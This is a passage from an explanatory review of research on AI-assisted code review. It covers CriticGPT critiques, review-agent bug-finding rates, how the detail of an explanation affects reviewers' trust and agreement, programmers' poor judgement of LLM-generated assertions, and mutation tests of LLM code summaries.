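A critique can persuade people too. When CriticGPT found fault with answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", other contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem. Without a critique, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap exists because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Much of the rest probably comes from real errors that the first contractor missed, but some may come from contractors believing an invented problem. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented problems.

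However, a critique is usually easier to check than a justification. In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, so it tests whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT wrote that a similarly named folder would also pass, which the reader can confirm in seconds by imagining a folder called `/safedir2`. In the payment example, a critic might write that `except Exception` also catches refused cards, and the reader would only have to check that claim against one line. To confirm that a description leaves out nothing important, the reader still has to read the whole diff.

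The two kinds of text also do different damage when they are wrong. A false criticism wastes time and may lead to a needless or harmful edit, while a false justification lets a defect through. Designers of review tools worry a great deal about wasted time, because developers stop reading a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer for which they deliberately accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a positive value on this formula:

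P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the tool should leave the comment out. The break-even point is 37.5%.

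Leaving comments out may lead people to take an empty review as a sign that the code is fine, a risk the formula doesn't include. The critic's output then works like a justification, but gives the reader nothing to check. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT raised no problems with the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted defects. Some of its comments elsewhere mixed praise with criticism, and one called a method's logic "sound" before suggesting more documentation.

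Neither experiment compared critiques with justifications of the same code. The argument that critiques are safer therefore depends on how easy they are to check, and applies only to the problems a critique mentions.

### Bug-finding by models in 2026

Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and newer models find far more defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agents could explore the project's code but weren't told that there was a bug.

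The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Results were up to 25.5% lower on another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge from outside the diff. The newest models in the comparison date from July 2026, so current ones may well do better.

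These rates are not comparable with ChatGPT's 42% on planted defects, because the bugs and programs are too different. They also count only the bugs found, so an agent that added several false alarms to each review would score just as well, as long as the real bug was among its top five comments.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They calculated this from separate results, without observing people and agents working together. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in the benchmark, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which gives (100 + 64.2) / 2 = 82.1. The calculation assumes that human reviewers would have found just as many bugs after reading the agent's comments. If the comments narrow people's search, as Tufano and colleagues believe, the real figure will be lower unless people review the code first.

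The agents in this benchmark also received the pull request's title and description, and in a few cases the text misled them. In one pull request to Selenium, a browser-automation project, the description and a code comment both stated what a faulty condition was supposed to do, and every model endorsed the condition. A reviewer who doubts a description and asks a model for a second opinion may therefore get an answer based partly on the same description.

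## The same recommendation with three amounts of explanation

The reviews that Tufano and colleagues supplied listed problems and left the verdict to the developer. A review tool can also give a verdict, and its designers then have to decide how much explanation to include. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a code change. The recommendation came alone, with reasons, or with reasons and further explanations attached to highlighted code. Participants reported the most trust in the AI when they had the fullest explanation, but they agreed with it most often when it gave reasons without the further explanations.

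### Nine changes and 34 reviewers

The researchers recruited participants in May 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and required fluent English, some programming experience and familiarity with Python. Sixteen worked as software engineers or developers, and eight were students. They rated their own Python proficiency at 3.2 out of 5 on average, so they were probably less skilled than the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

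Some people in a pilot study rushed, so the researchers made participants in the main study type a reason for every decision. One participant still finished in just over four minutes, compared with an average of 38, and the analysis includes everyone.

All nine pull requests came from TheAlgorithms/Python, a public collection of standard algorithms. Each changed fewer than 55 lines and made sense without the rest of the project. The project had merged four of them and rejected five. Every participant judged all nine, three with each amount of explanation. Each set of three had one easy, one medium and one hard change.

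OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the reviews in two steps. In the first, it listed its reasons and then recommended accepting or rejecting the change, an order meant to keep the two consistent. In the second, it explained each reason further and marked the code concerned. The model wrote this further explanation after making its recommendation, so it may have invented the explanation as a justification. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it reflects how the model reached its answer.

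### One review as participants saw it

One of the easy changes, *Improved Equilibrium Index of an Array*, edits a function that finds the position in a list where the numbers before and after have the same sum. In the list −7, 1, 5, 2, −4, 3, 0, that is the position of the 2, because the numbers on each side add up to −1. The old function took the list (`arr`) and its length (`size`). The change removes `size`, which is redundant because the program can work out the length from the list. The remaining edits adapt the loop and the documentation. The project merged the change, and the AI recommended accepting it.

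Participants in the recommendation-only condition saw the diff with "accept" or "reject" below it. Those who also got reasons saw five to ten comments in a panel beside the code, each with a short heading followed by one to three sentences. The comments totaled an average of 320 words per change and covered issues such as naming, documentation, error handling and correctness.

Participants given the full explanation saw the same panel, plus highlights on parts of the diff. Hovering over a highlight opened a passage that gave the evidence in the code, the reasoning from that evidence to the comment, and the comment's effect on the verdict. These passages added 473 words on average, so a participant could have almost 800 words to read about a change of a few dozen lines.

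After each set of three changes, participants rated seven statements about the AI, such as "I like using the [system X] for decision making." The researchers left out the questionnaire's only negative statement, "I am wary of the AI", because an earlier validation study had found the scale worked better without it. People who tend to agree with any statement will therefore look trusting. But each participant rated all three conditions, so this tendency shouldn't create differences between the conditions.

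### Trust and agreement

| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and highlighted explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 66.67% (68 of 102) | 89.22% (91 of 102) | 77.45% (79 of 102) |
| Mean time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Median time per change | 132 seconds | 124 seconds | 130 seconds |

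Comparing three conditions in pairs takes three tests, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies each p-value by three. Only two differences remained significant. Trust was higher with the full explanation than with the recommendation alone, and agreement was higher with reasons than with the recommendation alone. Review time didn't differ significantly between conditions.

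The study is therefore fairly good evidence that giving some explanation affects people differently from giving none. It is weaker evidence that trust and agreement diverge, because that depends on agreement falling between the reasons and the full explanation while trust rises or holds steady. Agreement fell by 12 decisions out of 102, with a corrected p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rise in trust between the same two conditions has a corrected p-value of 0.28. Gao and colleagues only hypothesize that trust keeps rising with detail while agreement peaks somewhere in the middle.

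If the gap held up, a company that chose a review tool by questionnaire would pick the highlighted explanations, while one that counted how often developers followed the tool would pick the plain reasons. Neither method would show which version helps developers catch more defects.

The individual questions also show that "trust" covers several attitudes. More explanation significantly raised participants' confidence in the AI and their belief that it could outperform a novice. It had no significant effect on how safe they felt relying on the AI for right answers, arguably the attitude closest to following a recommendation.

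### Whether detail gave reviewers more to dispute

Gao and colleagues suggest that the full explanation showed more of the AI's reasoning, which gave participants more to object to. Reasons alone may have made a recommendation sound sensible without giving participants enough detail to dispute.

Their best support comes from what participants wrote. Every response that the researchers classified as disagreeing with or doubting the AI's rationale came from someone who had the full explanation. One participant accepted a change the AI had recommended rejecting, and wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." If the participant was right, the explanation made it possible to see that the AI's reasons didn't support its recommendation, which is what people hope explanations will do.

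However, the project had rejected this change too, so by the study's standard the participant made a mistake. The participant also admitted being unsure they understood everything. People who saw only the reasons had the same comments and verdict in front of them, so they could also have noticed the contradiction. The highlighted passages may have made it easier to see because they stated how each comment affected the verdict, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

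Participants also rarely disputed the AI's reasoning openly. They disagreed with the AI 23 times with the full explanation and 11 times with reasons. Their written responses in the full-explanation condition referred to the AI only 11 times, and some of those references were deferential. One participant would have liked to run the code but trusted the AI on "a gut feeling". Open objections to the AI's reasoning therefore can't account for all 12 extra disagreements. Participants may have had objections they didn't write down, since they wrote mostly about the code itself and most often gave correctness as their reason for overriding the AI.

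The timings are harder to reconcile with the idea. Reading the extra 473 words would take almost two minutes at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, but participants with the full explanation spent only 19 seconds longer on average than those with reasons, and the difference in medians was 6 seconds. Most participants probably opened few of the passages, and they can't have disputed reasoning they never read. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the highlights drew attention away from the comments in the panel. This fits the timings better, because people who skim the comments have less chance to be persuaded by them.

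The comments with reasons total 320 words, which take about 80 seconds to read, yet participants who had them were slightly faster than participants with nothing extra to read. They must have skimmed the comments, spent less time on the code, or both. Times varied widely between reviews, so this is only suggestive, but the concern is that less time on the code would mean the comments had replaced some of the checking.

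### A recommendation that was always right

The AI's recommendation matched the project's real decision on all nine changes, so the participants who agreed with the AI 89% of the time were also scored as correct 89% of the time. As in Li, Treude and Turel's experiment on code comments, the result can't show whether the explanations informed people or only persuaded them.

If people followed bad advice as readily as good advice, a flawed change that the AI recommended accepting would get through 89% of the time with reasons, compared with 67% without them. Gao and colleagues kept the quality of the recommendations constant to isolate the effect of the explanations, and they acknowledge this limit.

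It is also unclear whether the bare recommendation influenced anyone, because no participant reviewed a change without a recommendation. Someone who ignored the AI and judged two thirds of the changes correctly would also have agreed with it two thirds of the time. None of the written responses in that condition mentioned agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, so many participants may have ignored it.

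These limits affect the paper's practical advice. Gao and colleagues suggest that short reasons may be enough if a team wants quick decisions that align with the AI, and that fuller explanations suit more deliberate review. But aligning with the AI is a sensible goal only if its recommendations are nearly always right, in which case the human reviewer adds little.

### A faulty shuffle and an imperfect answer key

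The software that assigned pull requests to conditions also had a fault. It shuffled them with a sorting routine that decided each comparison at random. Sorting routines are designed for consistent comparisons, and random ones make some orders more likely than others, so some changes appeared with a particular amount of explanation more often than they should have.

Every participant still saw an easy, a medium and a hard change in each condition, but changes of the same difficulty weren't interchangeable. The project had merged one of the three hard changes, for example, and rejected the other two. If participants were inclined to accept whatever they saw, agreement would be lower in any condition that happened to get more of the rejected changes, regardless of the explanations. Gao and colleagues can't rule this out, but they have published the assignments, so other researchers could compare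 decisions on the same change and see how much of the difference remains.

A project's decision to merge or close a pull request is also a weak standard of correctness. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 bug fixes by coding agents that projects had closed without merging. Of these, 15.3% were wrong or incomplete and 18.1% failed tests. But in 22.1% of cases another pull request had solved the problem, and 9.2% were closed for inactivity.

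Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 306 rejected fixes from the same collection of pull requests. They classed only 5.6% as incorrect and found no clear reason for the rejection of 49.3%. The two samples contain different mixes of agents, which may explain part of the gap between 15.3% and 5.6%. It also seems hard for outsiders to tell why a project rejected a change.

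Maintainers (the people who run a project) may reject a change they consider technically correct. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes one they closed because it didn't address the performance problems that mattered. Pull requests by people can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code. In *On Wasted Contributions* (2021), a lack of maintainer review was a factor in more than a fifth of the pull requests that contributors abandoned.

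Gao and colleagues' six criteria for choosing pull requests don't exclude changes that a project closed for reasons unrelated to quality. If a participant sensibly approved such a change, they would count the answer as wrong. The five rejected changes in the experiment may all have deserved rejection, and the researchers checked GPT-4o's reviews by hand, which offers some protection against this error.

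Merged changes can have faults too. The equilibrium change edits a line that introduces the command for testing the file, but leaves the wrong filename in the command, `equilibrium_index.py` instead of `equilibrium_index_in_array.py`. The mistake is minor and was there before the change, but Tufano and colleagues counted documentation that didn't match the code as a defect. A participant who rejected the change until someone fixed the command would have lowered both agreement and "accuracy".

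### The experiment that would separate the two effects

Gao and colleagues propose a future experiment that would test each of the three amounts of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations, giving six conditions.

The experiment should test whether explanations change how reviewers treat correct and flawed recommendations by different amounts. In a hypothetical case, reviewers follow half of the flawed recommendations when they see no explanation. If explanations mainly persuade, reviewers might follow more recommendations of both kinds, including 70% of the flawed ones. If explanations mainly inform, reviewers might follow more of the correct recommendations but only 30% of the flawed ones. Palod and colleagues' exam experiment used a similar design, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

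Such a study would need many more participants. If 34 people each judged nine changes and a third of the recommendations were flawed, each person would see one flawed recommendation per amount of explanation. With only 34 judgements of flawed recommendations for each amount, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 judgements for each amount.

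The researchers could get more of these judgements from each person by making half of the recommendations flawed. But participants might then notice that the AI was unreliable and start ignoring it. Bansal and colleagues suspected this had happened with their book reviews. A lower error rate would be more realistic, because reviewers are probably less guarded with a tool that is usually right, but it would require more people.

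The design should also separate wrong recommendations to accept from wrong recommendations to reject, because combining them could hide an increase in missed defects behind a fall in needless rejections. Planted defects would give a firmer standard than a project's decision to merge. An experiment on assertions, the checks that programmers write into tests, has already varied the correctness of both the code and its comments.

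## Accurate and inaccurate comments on correct and incorrect assertions

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, agreeing with the AI always meant being right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using wrong AI output as often as correct output. Programmers saw short model-written checks with accurate comments, inaccurate comments or none. They recognised 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the wrong ones, and comments gave no overall benefit. When a comment left something out, programmers judged less accurately than with an exact comment and felt more confident than with no comment.

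### One assertion with two faults

An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. A postcondition is an assertion about what should be true when a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) finishes. For a sorting function, it might check that the returned list is in ascending order.

Some researchers want models to turn plain-language descriptions into postconditions, written as assertions, so that developers can review one line instead of a whole function. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models write these assertions for HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 small Python tasks. With the best prompt, 77% of GPT-4's assertions were correct. In a separate test on Java projects, generated assertions caught 64 historical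 bugs. Reviewing assertions instead of code only works if developers notice the incorrect ones.

Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a HumanEval function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A model wrote an assertion equivalent to the code below, which does the search for a close pair as a separate step. Here `ret` is the function's result:

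```python
some_close_pair = any(abs(x - y) < threshold
                      for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
assert (not ret) or some_close_pair
```

In words, either the function returned False, or the list contains two unequal numbers `x` and `y` that are closer together than the threshold.

For the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return True because the two numbers are 0 apart, which is less than 0.5. When it does, `not ret` is false, so the assertion holds only if the `any` part finds a suitable pair. The condition `x != y` is presumably there to avoid comparing a number with itself. But `x` and `y` are values, not positions in the list, so the condition also excludes the pair 1.0 and 1.0. No pairs remain, so the `any` part is false and the assertion raises an error even though the function's answer is correct.

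If the function wrongly returned False for this list, the assertion would still pass, because it accepts False for every input. A function that always returned False would never fail the assertion.

Kaufman and colleagues call an assertion incorrect if it rejects at least one right result and incomplete if it accepts wrong ones, and this assertion has both faults.

### Ten versions of 26 functions

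The main experiment had 86 participants who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Each completed an online survey of ten items. Each item showed a function with a plain-language description and an assertion about the function, and most items also included a comment explaining the assertion. Participants decided whether the assertion was correct, rated how completely it captured the function's behaviour, and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. They were instructed to assume that the function was correct.

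The functions and assertions came from earlier work by Endres and colleagues (Endres is an author of both papers). The researchers kept 26 functions for which a model had written both a correct assertion and a logically wrong one, leaving out trivial and very long assertions. They paired each assertion with five comment conditions, giving 26 × 2 × 5 = 260 items. Models wrote all the comments, and the researchers sorted them by hand, treating each comment as an assertion and comparing it with the actual one.

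The examples below use `common`, a function that returns a sorted list of the distinct elements two lists share. Its correct assertion checks that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats.

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equivalent | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted with no repeats. |
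| Stricter | Adds a requirement | As above, but each element must also appear exactly once in each list. |
| Looser | Leaves out a requirement | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted. |
| Incorrect | Adds and leaves out requirements | The result contains all the elements that the lists share. |
| None | | |

The incorrect comment in this example fairly describes what the function should do, but the assertion doesn't check that every shared element is present and would accept an empty list. Someone who compared the comment only with the function's description would find nothing wrong with it.

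With the assertion standing in for the code, the design covers all four combinations of right or wrong code and faithful or unfaithful explanation.

### Half of the wrong assertions got through

Participants judged 73.9% of the correct assertions to be correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones to be incorrect. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.94 (p < 0.001). Odds are successes divided by failures, so they are 73.9 / 26.1 = 2.83 for correct assertions and 49.0 / 51.0 = 0.96 for incorrect ones. Their ratio is about 2.95, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

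Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting. Guessing doesn't explain their 49% score on the incorrect assertions, because people who guessed would also have scored about 50% on the correct ones.

The worst case was the function `common`. Its incorrect assertion requires the result to equal a list of the values in the first input that also occur in the second, including duplicates. For the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it expects [1, 1], but the right result is [1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one. For another function, `match_parens`, 82% recognised the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. The overall tendency to accept assertions is therefore an average over functions with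 very different results.

Participants were about equally confident whether they judged an assertion correctly or incorrectly, and whether the assertion itself was correct or incorrect; the averages ranged from 3.98 to 4.14. The researchers did not find that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed it. On correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that finding a fault takes effort. The extra time could also come from participants stopping to confirm a fault they already suspected.

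Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people leaned towards accepting the assertions because programmers may be too willing to accept AI output, or because it is harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't test the first explanation because it included no assertions written by people.

Some evidence supports the second. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, and they were almost equally confident either way. The researchers suspect that many stopped once they found one winning plan, when they should have considered every plan the rules allowed.

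The same shortcut would fail on `has_close_elements`. Someone who tries the list [1.0, 1.2, 5.0] with a threshold of 0.5 will see the assertion pass, as it should. The fault shows up just when the list's only close pair is a repeated number.

Participants rated correct assertions as slightly more complete than incorrect ones (2.66 against 2.35). Among correct assertions, completeness ratings rose with the share of buggy programs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues interpret this as an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the ratings would be a poor guide to which assertions miss bugs.

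### Comments that left something out

The researchers preregistered the prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. The results mostly did not support this prediction. Two comparisons showed significant differences, each with a different baseline.

| Comparison | Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment against no comment | Accuracy | No significant improvement, even with exact comments | > 0.1 |
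| Looser against exact | Accuracy | Odds of a right judgement multiplied by 0.58 | 0.037 |
| Looser against no comment | Accuracy | 54.3% against 62.7% | None given |
| Looser against no comment | Confidence (out of 5) | 4.25 against 3.99 | 0.005 |

The paper doesn't give an accuracy percentage for exact comments, but it can be estimated from the odds ratio. Accuracy of 54.3% with looser comments means odds of 1.19, and dividing by the odds ratio of 0.58 gives odds of 2.05, or about 67%. Accuracy was therefore roughly 67% with exact comments, 63% with none and 54% with looser ones. The 67% figure is approximate because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between items.

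Kaufman and colleagues attribute the harm to "low-quality" comments, but their evidence concerns only the looser ones. They report no significant drop in accuracy for stricter or incorrect comments. A false claim may do less harm than an omission because it gives the reader something to catch. Everything in a looser comment is true of the assertion, so a reader who checks each claim will find no error. "Retries on timeout" in the payment example is likewise true but incomplete. The business users in Virk and Liu's study were also better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions.

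The rise in confidence is the firmer of the two results. A Bonferroni correction for comparing each of the four kinds of comment with no comment would raise its p-value from 0.005 to 0.02. For the other result, the same correction for comparing exact comments with each of the three inaccurate kinds would raise the p-value from 0.037 to 0.11. The researchers made no correction, arguing that they had fitted only three main statistical models for this question.

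The evidence for the drop from 62.7% to 54.3% is weaker still. The survey produced about 720 usable judgements, or roughly 144 per comment condition, so a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 11 points. There is therefore good evidence that comments with omissions made people more confident without making them more accurate than no comment did, but only suggestive evidence that such comments made them less accurate.

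The rise in confidence is consistent with an earlier experiment by Börstler and Paech, which Li and colleagues cite. Programmers in that experiment perceived code as more readable when it had comments, regardless of how good the comments were.

If comments merely persuaded people to accept assertions, they would have raised accuracy on correct assertions and lowered it on incorrect ones. Kaufman and colleagues found no such difference, but they had only about 70 judgements for each combination of assertion and comment and could easily have missed a moderate one. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether comments inform people or persuade them.

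Participants spent about 94 seconds on an item without a comment and 115 seconds on one with an exact comment, so even the best comments didn't save time. The extra 20 seconds or so went to reading and comparing, and any gain in accuracy was too small to detect.

### Reasoning aloud

To see how people reached their judgements, the researchers watched ten more programmers, seven of them professionals, think aloud as they each worked through five functions. The researchers chose the three functions where survey accuracy had differed most between correct and incorrect assertions, and the two where it had differed least. Every assertion came with an exact comment.

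In 31 of the 50 responses, the programmer read the function's description or the comment first, then used the code to confirm what they expected. They went back and forth in 10 responses and started from the code in only 7. The code reviewers Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched also formed expectations from the text first.

Kaufman and colleagues identified five ways of judging an assertion, which people often combined:

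- Comparing clauses: matching each part of the assertion with a part of the function. One participant noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion".
- Walking through the logic: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Trying an example that should pass.
- Trying an example that should fail.
- Intuition: deciding that the assertion looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

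Comparing clauses worked well when the assertion had the same parts as the description. In the survey, the odds of a correct judgement were about twice as high for assertions that checked the type of the result or required an exact numerical equality, both of which are easy to match with a description. The odds were lower for assertions of the form "if this, then that", although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The assertion for `has_close_elements` has this form, and only 18% of participants recognised the incorrect version.

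A counterexample is the surest way to show that an assertion is wrong. Participants used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and wanted to confirm it. Few looked for counterexamples to assertions that seemed correct. Participants relied on intuition in 12 responses, and 7 of those were wrong.

The ten programmers did much better than the survey participants. They made 11 mistakes in 50 judgements and called 29 assertions incorrect, when 30 were. These totals imply that they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions, or 80%, compared with 49% for survey participants on the same five functions.

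The accurate comments may have contributed, but exact comments made little difference in the survey. A more likely reason is that people find it harder to say yes quickly when they have to explain their reasoning to a researcher. Slowing people down also reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. The evidence here is only suggestive, because there were ten participants and no comparison group.

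### Why an accurate comment may not expose a wrong assertion

Suppose the faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` came with this comment: "If the function returns True, the list contains two different numbers that are closer together than the threshold." The comment is accurate if "different" means unequal. But a reader may take "two different numbers" to mean two separate entries in the list, which is what the function should check for. That reader could then believe the assertion is correct, even though the code itself is unambiguous.

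Judging an assertion mostly meant comparing it with the function. Even an unambiguous, accurate comment only restates the assertion in English, so participants would still have had to make that comparison. Such a comment should help people who struggle to read the code, but these participants could all read Python.

Siu and colleagues tested almost exactly this by showing participants some rules as formulas and others as English translations of the formulas. Participants preferred the English, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers recommend showing example outcomes alongside the rules. A comment that mentioned the list [1.0, 1.0] would probably expose the fault in `has_close_elements` in seconds, but a model that could pick out that example would be writing a critique.

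Comments help when they contain the answer to the reader's question. In Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues' *Viverra* (2026), a model wrote C programs with assertions, and software tried to prove each assertion. The tool turned the proven ones into plain-language comments. Online workers with an IT background answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, and those who saw the comments did better on eight. On one question, about the order of a program's output, accuracy was 40% without the comments and 100% with them.

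However, the researchers had based each question on one of the proven assertions, so workers who had comments could look for the answer there. The comments had also passed a check on a simplified version of the program, so trusting them was sensible. Kaufman and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to decide whether a claim was true, and an accurate restatement of a claim doesn't show whether it is true.

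Results on ordinary programming tasks are mixed too. *Commenting source code* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises an experiment in which 277 programmers did small tasks using, fixing and extending code. The kind of comments in the code did not significantly affect whether their answers were correct.

### From assertions to code changes

An assertion can stand for two things in code review. The first is code that may contain a fault, with the comment as its explanation, which is how the experiment tests the effect of comments. The second is a description of the function. Participants knew the functions were correct and could see the code, but they still missed about half of the incorrect assertions, which misdescribed what the functions did. The second reading is more worrying for pull requests, because they are described in prose, which is far less precise than an assertion.

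Participants had an advantage over reviewers because they could assume the function was correct. A reviewer has to work out what the code should do, often from a description by the same model that wrote the code. Reviewers can run tests, though, and the faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` raises an error the first time a test uses [1.0, 1.0], but they can't check a pull request description by running it.

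The functions were also tiny, and most needed only a single assertion. Kaufman and colleagues expect the problems to be worse in more complex code, which seems likely for omissions, since a longer change has more to leave out. The lack of benefit from accurate comments may generalize less well. Reading one line of code takes little effort, so a comment can't save much. In the maze experiments, highlighting the route helped only when the maze was large, and an accurate summary of a change across forty files might help far more than a comment on one line.

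The comments came from old models, mainly GPT-3.5. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this matters little because they studied people's understanding, not models' ability. Their argument is reasonable for accuracy, since they sorted the comments by hand. It is less convincing for persuasiveness, because newer models write more fluently and readers who rarely find mistakes in their comments may check less.

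Newer models still write wrong specifications. In Zhang and Zhai's *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which uses functions from real Python and Java projects, GPT-5's postconditions were correct on the first attempt 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63%. In 54% of the 50 failures the researchers examined, the model had misused the specification language, an error that a computer can often detect without a reviewer. In another 34%, it had required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported, which is much closer to the mistakes that Kaufman and colleagues' participants missed.

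Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, also used HumanEval, but with two small recent models and a different formal language. A specification passed only if it accepted right results and rejected the wrong results of every buggy program they tried. About 21% of GPT-5.4 mini's specifications passed, as did 49% of those by Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning mode on. Larger models probably do better, but a developer who reviews specifications from small models like these will see many wrong ones.

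## Whether a summary changes when the code's behaviour changes

The comments that seemed to mislead people about assertions left something out. An explanation can also go wrong by describing what the code appears meant to do instead of what it does. This does no harm when the code works, because both descriptions are the same. They differ when the code has a bug, which is when a reviewer most needs to know what it does. In the payment example, "retries on timeout" describes what the agent intended, but the code retries on every error.

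### One edit and two summaries

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested for this error by adding bugs to programs. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made one small edit that changed the program's behaviour, and asked again in a fresh session. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the comparison revealed the edit.

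Software testers call such edits mutations, and normally use them to check whether a set of tests catches faults. Some of the edits here removed, repeated or moved a statement, some changed a value, and the rest changed a comparison or a piece of arithmetic. This one changes a value:

```diff
 def get_min(self):
     if not self.heap:
         return None
-    return self.heap[0]
+    return self.heap[-1]
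```

A heap stores items so that a program can fetch the smallest one quickly, and this one is a list with the smallest item first. The original function returns the first item, `self.heap[0]`, and the edited one returns the last, `self.heap[-1]`. For the heap [1, 3, 2, 7], the original returns 1 and the edited version returns 7. GPT-4 summarised both versions with the same sentence: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap." It received only the finished code each time. A diff like the one above would have made the change much easier to notice.

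GPT-4 sometimes described the code's original behaviour after an edit had changed it. One program measured how full a table was by dividing the number of items by the number of slots. The edited version multiplied them, but the summary still used the word "divided". An edit to another program made a function print customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still described the function as listing wallet balances.

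Other summaries were too general to reveal the edit. For example, when the researchers removed a function's return value, neither summary had described what the function returned. A general summary isn't necessarily false, and Khatib and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind, so their accuracy figures don't measure the share of summaries without false statements.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

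In the first experiment, the researchers made 324 edits to 12 Python programs that they had created with GPT-4 and adjusted by hand. GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of the edits to single functions, but only 33.3% of those to programs with one class (a bundle of data and related functions), 28.4% of those to programs with several classes, and 17.3% of those to multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once.

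Length probably explains part of this fall. The programs had a median of 60 lines when GPT-4 passed and 116 when it failed. An explanation of a longer program has to leave more out, so it can fail the test without saying anything false. Each level of complexity also had only three programs, so the order of the three lower figures might change with different programs.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the newer GPT-5.2 did much better in a second experiment. The researchers made three edits to each of 50 programs written by people and tested both models.

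| Kind of edit | Revealed by GPT-4 | Revealed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| Comparison or arithmetic changed | 44% | 88% |
| Value changed | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 did better here than on the first 12 programs as a whole (38.9%), which Khatib and colleagues attribute to the simpler code. But most of the 50 programs were single functions, and GPT-4 had previously scored 76.5% on single functions, so it did considerably worse on comparable code. Its own code may have been easier for it to summarise, and the new problems were deliberately difficult and unlikely to be in its training data.

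GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 edits. The researchers didn't test it on the larger programs where GPT-4 did worst, so its 85.3% success rate is close to a best case. Newer models probably miss fewer.

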